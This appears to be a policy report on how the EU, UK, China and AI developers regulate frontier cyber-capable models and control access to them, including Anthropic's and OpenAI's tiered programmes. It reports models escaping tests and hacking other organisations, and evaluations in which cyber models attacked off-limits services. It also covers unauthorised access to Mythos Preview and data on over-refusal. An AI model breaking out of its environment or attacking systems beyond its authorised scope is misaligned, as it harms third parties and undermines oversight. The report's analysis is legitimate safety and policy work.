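The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, even one based elsewhere, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a very capable model causes harm that affects the whole EU market or society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from intruders.

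A Code of Practice explains how to carry out these duties. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act. Other developers must prove compliance in other ways. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must consider. Its definition covers models that enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by automatically finding vulnerabilities or writing exploits.

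Signatories report to the Commission's AI Office on each such model by the time they release it. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, describes the safeguards and their limits, and includes any available reviews by outside evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify this. Signatories normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

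Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in July 2026 that advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*). But the developer is responsible for this evaluation and decides by its own criteria whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office may see the report only on release day, or up to 15 business days later if it has received a shorter version and trusts that the developer is acting in good faith. Companies therefore still decide whether to release a model, as they do under their own frameworks, though officials can check their reasoning and penalise developers that broke the rules.

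Signatories must also report serious incidents involving their models. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the developer learns of the model's involvement:

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
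| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

### What the Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the powers it has over developers that don't comply. The Commission can demand information, order access to a model for testing, require stronger safeguards, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

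Unlike American and British testers, the European Commission does not need developers' consent. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer stop logging the tests, which would keep the company from learning exactly what the officials tried.

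In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the Act. Such a restriction could take effect as abruptly as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did. But the EU has published the grounds and the procedure, and a developer facing a fine gets the preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. Because the emergency power requires an infringement, a developer that complied with the Act could presumably still release a model that alarmed officials.

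The Commission may lack the people to use these powers well. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission acknowledges that most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU, and it expects its planned European testing capacity to start only in 2027. Until then, it can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel that advises it on the Act.

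### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 1 September the European Commission announced that it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). By mid-October it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

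On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

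Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code gives the Commission some support, because signatories promise to report serious incidents, including cyberattacks, throughout a model's life. But the Code only explains how to comply with the Act and can't extend it to exempt activities. If the lawyers are right, a European company hacked by a model under test would have to rely on other laws, even though the damage would be the same as from a model on sale.

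### British advice on the "patch wave"

The British government has relied on voluntary cooperation with AI developers and advice to everyone else. While Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, blamed technical debt, the weaknesses that build up when developers put off security work. According to Computer Weekly, he expected a "forced correction" across all types of software.

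The NCSC recommended patching internet-facing devices first, then cloud services and internal machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. This order makes sense because attackers can reach internet-facing devices without an account. The agency also wanted organisations to install updates by default, except on safety-critical systems. But that exception covers many of the slowest systems to patch, such as medical equipment. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* notes that the agency also asked software makers for safer designs, including memory-safe code, which would prevent many of the memory errors that Mythos Preview found.

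In separate advice, summarised in Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, the NCSC says organisations that want to use AI to search their own code need staff who can weed out false alarms and fix the real flaws, or the search will achieve little. They also have to consider whether they may send confidential source code to an outside AI company.

All of this advice is voluntary, as is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The code mainly concerns attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting training data, rather than attacks that people carry out with AI. The government intended it as the basis for an international technical standard.

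### China's plans

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control. The standards could reduce cyber risk well beyond China if they limit models' hacking abilities, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

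So far, the best-known precautions are the developers' own. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which gave defenders some time. But the built-in safeguards of both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 failed when outsiders tested them.

The Commission can restrict the sale of a Chinese model in the EU, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Chinese government could act earlier, by ordering a company under its control to test a model or keep its weights private before anyone has a copy. Such an order would remove one of the main attractions of Chinese models, but it would also benefit China's own hospitals and banks.

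### Asking for access to American models

In April, European officials learned that Mythos Preview had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used every day, but no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries demanded access, according to The Next Web. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate.

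On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. The next day, Anthropic announced about 150 new participants, which CPO Magazine reported came from around 15 countries. NATO also joined the programme.

But ENISA did not begin testing until around September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes months of argument over what the agency would get, interrupted by the American ban on foreign access to Mythos 5 and by limits that remained after the ban ended. ENISA eventually received Mythos 5 for defensive use only, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an insider, Britain's AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either, although it had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos.

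By the time ENISA, a European cyber-defence agency, began testing, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which in one test wrote almost as many working exploits as the American model Mythos Preview. The restrictions on Mythos Preview had delayed ENISA's access to it for about as long as they had delayed attackers' access to a comparable ability.

It's hard to say how much Europe lost. A bank that runs widely used software benefits from a patch whoever found the flaw, and publicly available models were already good at finding flaws. The loss is greater for software that only Europeans use, because Anthropic's American partners have little reason to examine it. A government that can't test a model also has to rely on others to judge how urgent the danger is.

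The Commission accepts that developers may have good safety reasons to restrict access, but complains that none of them explain how they choose who gets it. With ENISA, it is writing a "blueprint" of criteria for European authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers, due by the end of 2026. The blueprint will also cover what to do if a company or a foreign government cuts off access, as happened in June. The blueprint creates no new obligations, so Anthropic and OpenAI can ignore it.

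A European frontier model would reduce the dependence, but the Commission estimates that building one would require hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. The Commission may soon be investigating Anthropic while ENISA depends on the company for access to Mythos. Nothing public suggests that either side has used its position as leverage, but clear criteria for access would make that harder.

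### Banks and their supervisors

Financial authorities were among the first to react to Mythos. An article by Mozur and Satariano, listed in the *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, reported emergency responses from central banks and intelligence agencies around the world. CPO Magazine reports that banks in Europe attended a meeting where they were urged to spend far more on cybersecurity.

The European Central Bank had to ask for access to Mythos like everyone else, but European supervisors have more power over banks. In its July plan, the Commission called on financial companies to prepare for more frequent AI-powered attacks and install patches faster, and told member states to take these risks into account when supervising them. This is one of the few places where binding law supports advice about faster patching, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already obliges financial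 companies to manage risks to their computer systems.

### Joint statements and shared testing

Countries outside Europe issued similar warnings. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It warned that AI could reportedly cut the time needed to find flaws and build exploits from months to hours. Australia's cyber agency said that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries. The agency no longer considered it safe to assume that attackers would be many months behind the frontier, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

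On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) published a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform cyber attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They urged business leaders to patch faster, control access more strictly and prepare for incidents (Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*).

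The statement is a call to action and puts no legal duty on companies. US membership of the alliance also did not guarantee the other members access to American models. When the statement appeared, the US still banned foreign access to Mythos 5 and did not exempt citizens of the other four countries.

Cooperation on testing has gone a little further. Britain's AISI coordinates a network of government testing bodies, including the EU's AI Office, that develops common methods for evaluating frontier models. The European Commission also wants the G7 countries to cooperate on standards and evaluation. Common methods would help governments compare results, but they wouldn't give a country access to models it can't already test.

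## Who may use the strongest cyber models, and on what terms?

ENISA had to negotiate for Mythos because Anthropic decides who may use its strongest models, as OpenAI does for its own. Both companies use tiered access, in which vetted users face fewer restrictions than the public. A user's tier depends on who they are and what work they do.

Wording alone rarely reveals a user's intent, so it helps to know who is asking. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI company for help proving that a flaw is exploitable, and 10 of them are criminals. Refusing everyone would stop the criminals but also 990 defenders, while helping everyone would help the criminals too. If the company instead checked identities and professional records, it might admit 600 defenders and one criminal. Most of the useful work could then go ahead, and nine criminals would be refused. So would 390 defenders, who may be just as honest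 but have less paperwork.

### What the public gets

The public versions of Claude and GPT run behind cyber classifiers, systems that read requests or answers and block or reroute those that look like attack work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's safeguards for public models are conservative and "block most cyber work". Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, says anyone can ask Claude to review code for security problems, find vulnerabilities in their own source code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts. But the classifiers may interrupt a user who wants to analyse malware or check that an exploit works.

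Anthropic lets the public use its models to find flaws but makes it hard to confirm them by exploiting them. This fits the evidence on Mythos Preview, which improved most clearly at writing exploits. This distinction is hard to enforce, though, because a classifier can't easily determine whose source code it is processing.

Some blocks apply to everyone. According to Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's programme for vetted users, Anthropic divided blocked work into two categories before October. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have little or no defensive purpose, and Anthropic unblocked them for nobody. High-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, has clear defensive uses, so Anthropic could unblock it for vetted users.

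Anthropic knew its classifiers would flag honest users. When it released Fable 5 in June, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company was being deliberately conservative. Some legitimate security work might also go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

OpenAI screens requests with filters outside the model and has also trained the model to refuse some of the requests that get past them. The model can therefore still refuse a user whom OpenAI exempts from the filters. The public version of GPT-6 Astra does perform defensive tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

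### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began by giving access to Mythos Preview to a group of organisations it chose itself. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Most of the launch partners make products that many others depend on, so one repair can protect millions of machines.

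The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Split evenly among the roughly 200 organisations that had joined by June, the credits would come to $500,000 each, enough for about 25 searches like the $20,000 one that found the old OpenBSD flaw. That amount would matter far more to a small foundation than to Microsoft.

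On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, because anyone who broke into a partner's account could also use the model.

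Anthropic would not name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check how well they met this standard. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a Financial Times report that the new members came from the other four Five Eyes countries, eight continental European countries including France and Germany, and India, Japan and South Korea.

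Choosing members by the size of the possible damage makes sense when a company can supervise only a few members. But it excludes companies such as a regional software maker whose product runs in twenty hospitals, and it gives applicants no definite criteria to meet. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of these.

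### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic already had a second programme, the Cyber Verification Program, to which security professionals could apply. It reduced the safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet for those who passed vetting, but it had only one level of access and did not include Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1 to all of them. By then, Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Glasswing's members moved to the highest tier and did not have to reapply for the current models.

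A later version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which also covers Mythos 5.2, sets these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, building detection tools, assessing and validating flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
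| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Account and device security | Multi-factor login | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
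| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as flight software, power grids and the networks that carry payments between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company. Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access, because they mainly protect their systems and don't attack them.

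#### What applicants have to prove

An individual applicant needs a paid Claude plan and a physical government photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Applicants describe their security work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number as well.

For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the applicant:

- A company's own red team needs proof that the company takes security seriously, for example a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. It names its leader and confirms that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. It also supplies professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report.
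- An established testing firm can rely on one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw.
- A smaller firm without such a credential must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and show evidence of recent work.
- A government red team names its leader, confirms that its tests have approval and supplies the same kind of professional evidence as a company team.

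Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with a third party, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This makes it harder to apply as a fake security firm, but a skilled team that started its business six months ago has to wait. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier than the one they requested can use it in the meantime, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

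An organisation applying for Specialized Access must show that it has permission to test such systems and explain which tasks it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic then reviews the application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic doesn't say what standards officials apply or whether they can veto an applicant. A European company that tests power grids therefore needs to pass a review involving American officials. Under Trump's June order, a developer and the government would similarly choose the first trusted partners together.

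Anthropic also considers where applicants are and whom they serve. It may turn down applicants if local law could force them to hand over their access, or if someone might divert the model to other uses. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers could repurpose tools that the firm obtained for defensive use.

#### Keys, stored data and banned work

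Vetting a customer achieves little if someone else can take over the account. One weak point is the API key, a string of characters that lets a program use the model without a person logging in, because anyone who copies the key can use it. Defense Access users of Anthropic's developer console may use only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December they may not use keys at all. Console users in the two higher tiers must already switch keys off. Without keys, programs need another way to prove their identity, which Anthropic recommends setting up early.

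The user caps similarly limit how many people could misuse the model or have their accounts stolen. Only members of the team named in the application may join a Red Team or Specialized group. In the console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone.

By default, Anthropic stores members' data, and people review conversations that automated monitors flag. This helps the company spot an attack split into many harmless-looking requests. But a security team's conversations can describe unpatched holes in its own systems, so the stored conversations become another target for attackers. Organisations that already have an exemption from data storage for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data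 in cloud infrastructure they control.

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious aim. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a vetted penetration tester has no extra freedom to ask about dangerous biology. Classifiers can still wrongly flag permitted work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

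### Results without direct access

Anthropic gives some defenders a model's findings but not access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to ask for an attack.

Since 21 August, customers on the Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan code they own, through a product called Claude Security. For each flaw, it returns ratings of severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested fix that a person must approve. Customers can't interact with Mythos 5 directly through the product. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle.

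This arrangement reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. An attacker who managed to submit someone else's code would still get a useful list of flaws, although they would have to write the exploit with another model. So it matters whether Anthropic can verify that customers own the code they scan.

Members of the Cyber Verification Program may use their access only for their own organisation's code and systems and for independent research such as bug bounties. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service. The simplest case is a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude and give the client a finished report. Anthropic has also begun accepting applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

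Volunteers who maintain open-source projects may have no time to run a scanner. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure such projects. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects that sign up, using the company's strongest models. The company also started a programme that provides engineers, models and research on attackers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

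### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 by relaxing the rules on general-purpose models. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of four models it released that year specifically for security work. In May it introduced Daybreak, a broader initiative to give defenders its models and tools, according to The Hacker News (2026).

By June, OpenAI offered three levels of access. The public used GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, verified defenders used the same model with more precise ones, and a smaller group used GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners had access to an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that month, and that OpenAI was discussing the model and future releases with the US government.

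Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted in August that many defenders still met frequent refusals. On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as examining malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit writing, and gives users a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

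OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains what each tier changes. Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model could still refuse. OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
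| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference in this test, because the model's own training blocks nearly everything the filters would have caught. A researcher who joins Blue to write exploits will probably gain little. OpenAI chose requests that belong in Red, so the test does not show how often Blue helps with malware analysis or other defensive tasks.

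A large part of what Red offered was a model that would not refuse the work, since GPT-5.6-Cyber did not outperform Sol on every test. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench in its standard setting, and on a test of finding and reporting flaws, where OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes too short.

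#### Which models each tier unlocks

Approval for Daybreak does not reduce refusals on every model. The rules that OpenAI listed in November were:

| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
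| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue members can use Astra, but it refuses them as often as it refuses the public. They get fewer refusals only with less capable models such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI was working on extending the relaxed version of Astra to Blue members, and in its November announcements it mentioned early access for more organisations and individual researchers.

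Even after approval, an administrator must enable the reduced refusals, and in OpenAI's Codex programming app the user must also turn on a switch, so ordinary work can continue under normal safeguards. OpenAI forbids members to pass their access on to customers or build it into a product, though it has a separate partner programme for companies that serve outside clients.

#### Terms for individuals

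An individual can apply only for Blue. The applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. A passkey stored in software doesn't count. The required security settings also disable passwords and login codes sent by text message, which criminals can steal with a fake website. OpenAI first announced the key requirement for 1 September and later gave existing members until 1 October.

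A user who loses every registered login method and the recovery keys can lose the account permanently. This is inconvenient, but a criminal who stole a Blue account would benefit from somebody else's identity check.

OpenAI does not automatically exempt members from data storage either. In late October it told Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that users feared OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at the company, said afterwards that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. The difference matters to researchers because their sessions may contain methods they sell or unpatched flaws.

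#### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, and rated it Critical, the same level as Astra. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could greatly strengthen attacks if criminals got hold of it.

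Red members need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. By default, their programs must also connect from networks that OpenAI has approved, so a stolen key alone won't work elsewhere. OpenAI also created a Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), OpenAI planned to offer the model to all Red customers within weeks. This suggests that OpenAI meant the extra approval to phase in the model, not to create a permanent third tier.

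Vetting customers doesn't help if the model attacks something that the customer never authorised. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI tested this by giving the model a hard task in an environment with easily hacked services that were off limits. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red customers had been using since August. OpenAI saw no violations when it added the instructions. This is a large improvement, though real networks have less obvious boundaries than the test.

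OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra at most cyber tasks. Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. If Irregular is right, a Red customer still waiting for approval can do much of the same work with Astra.

### How the two programmes compare

Anthropic and OpenAI ask for similar proof of identity and purpose, but they restrict different things.

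| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers above the public | Defense, Red Team and Specialized | Blue and Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Open to individuals | Defense Access | Blue |
| Tier for writing exploits | Red Team | Red |
| Newest models with relaxed safeguards | In every tier, to different degrees | Only in Red |
| Login for individuals | Multi-factor, phishing-resistant from 15 December | Physical security key |
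| User limit | None by default, 75 or 25, depending on the tier | No stated number; administrators choose the approved users |
| Data storage | Required, with some exemptions | No automatic exemption |
| Work for clients | With separate approval | Only through a separate partner programme |
| US government's part | Reviews Specialized Access applications with Anthropic | No stated part in reviewing applications |

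For a lone researcher, the biggest difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is which models they offer. Anthropic gives verified individuals access to its Mythos models but limits the work they can do with them, while OpenAI reduces refusals for verified individuals only on models less capable than Astra. Anthropic's approach gives honest researchers better tools, but it relies more on classifiers to keep users within their tier. Anthropic's policy also changed quickly. In April it considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and six months later anyone with a passport and a paid plan could apply to use its successor.

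Google used a simpler form of staged access. Riley notes that when Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, it gave vetted security defenders the model first.

### One request, four users

Suppose a user is running an old version of a program on an isolated test machine. The program's maker has announced a flaw in that version, and the user asks a model to confirm that someone could exploit it there. The user would use the answer to decide how urgently to update the real system.

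**A member of the public** could probably get Claude or GPT to explain the announcement, check whether the installed version has the flaw and help with the update. The final step, proving the flaw with an attack, could trigger a classifier. The user might then get a refusal or, on a model with rerouting, an answer from a weaker model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could tell from the request alone whether the test machine belongs to the user.

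A lone researcher with Defense Access could use Mythos to validate the flaw, because that tier covers validation. OpenAI's Blue tier covers assessing flaws and checking patches, and GPT-6 Sol would be a better choice there than Astra. But if the only convincing proof is a new working exploit, the researcher would need Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, and individuals can't apply for either. The researcher could still update the program without the proof or ask an approved testing firm to produce it.

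**A company red team** approved for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red could have the model write and run the exploit on the test machine. Anthropic requires someone with authority over the machine to approve the test in advance. OpenAI recommends isolating the machine from the internet and specifying which systems the model may access. If the machine controlled part of a power grid, the team might need Specialized Access.

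If **the user states a malicious aim**, such as by adding that the real target is a competitor's server, both companies prohibit the request in every tier, even though the first step takes place on the user's own machine. A vetted customer who wrote this could lose access altogether. A criminal who leaves it out sends the same request as the other three users, so the companies have to rely on their identity checks and monitoring.

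## Do access restrictions work, and what do they cost defenders?

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest models to gain time. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations in April 2026, it wanted to give them a head start on fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The restriction only has to keep attackers away from such models until enough repairs are in place.

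### The head start as a sum

Suppose a new model can find 300 serious flaws in a widely used program. The maintainers get the model first and repair 50 flaws a month, and users take another month to install each repair. If attackers get an equally good model after five months, users will have installed the first four months' repairs, which fix 200 flaws, or two-thirds of the total. If attackers get it after two months, users will have installed only the first month's repairs, which fix one-sixth of the flaws.

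The benefit therefore depends on how long the head start lasts and what share of the important flaws defenders fix during it. If the people who maintain the code don't have access to the model, even a long head start achieves little.

It is fairly clear that defenders' head start with Mythos Preview lasted about five months from its announcement. It ended, or nearly ended, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) had reported a month after the announcement that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws. But OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 behind safeguards and gave the less restricted version only to vetted defenders, so most attackers gained little from it.

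Mozilla announced on 21 April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). This is the best evidence that a head start can work, but nobody knows how many serious flaws Firefox still has, so nobody can estimate what share Mozilla fixed. Older models might also have found some of the 271. Mozilla has paid security staff, and across all the software that Anthropic had searched, maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws by early April.

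A fair test compares the restriction with a public release on the same day, which would have given the model to more defenders but also to attackers. Restricting access looks best for browsers and operating systems, where a few well-staffed organisations maintain code that billions of people run and can deliver updates quickly. It looks worst for software with thousands of small owners, most of whom Anthropic would never have invited.

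### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that they belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members gather information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access. To guess where Anthropic kept the model, they used details of the company's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

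The group used the model regularly for two weeks and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. A source said the group wanted to play with new models and didn't want to cause damage. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, it had found no evidence that the group had got beyond that environment or affected its core systems. But Hawley notes in *Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI Reportedly Accessed by Unauthorized Group Days After Launch* that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access or whether it had used the model's attack abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published answers since, or said what it changed. It later introduced expiring keys and user limits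 for approved customers, but these customer controls would not have stopped a contractor's employee.

David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said China must already have broken in, but gave no evidence.

A few curious people with access are far less dangerous than a public release. Nobody reported that they had copied the model's weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. The two weeks are more worrying, because Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that its own monitoring had missed the group. A spy agency that got in the same way would not have demonstrated its access to a journalist. The leak is therefore little evidence of how well restrictions protect against ordinary criminals,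 who would need access in large numbers to do widespread damage, but it weakens the case that restrictions keep a model from a capable state.

### Stolen accounts and evaded filters

Attackers can also take over an approved user's account. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September 2026. If each of the 2,000 had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing an approved account to an attacker, OpenAI should expect two such thefts a year. Admitting more defenders raises the expected number, which is why both companies have strict rules on keys and devices.

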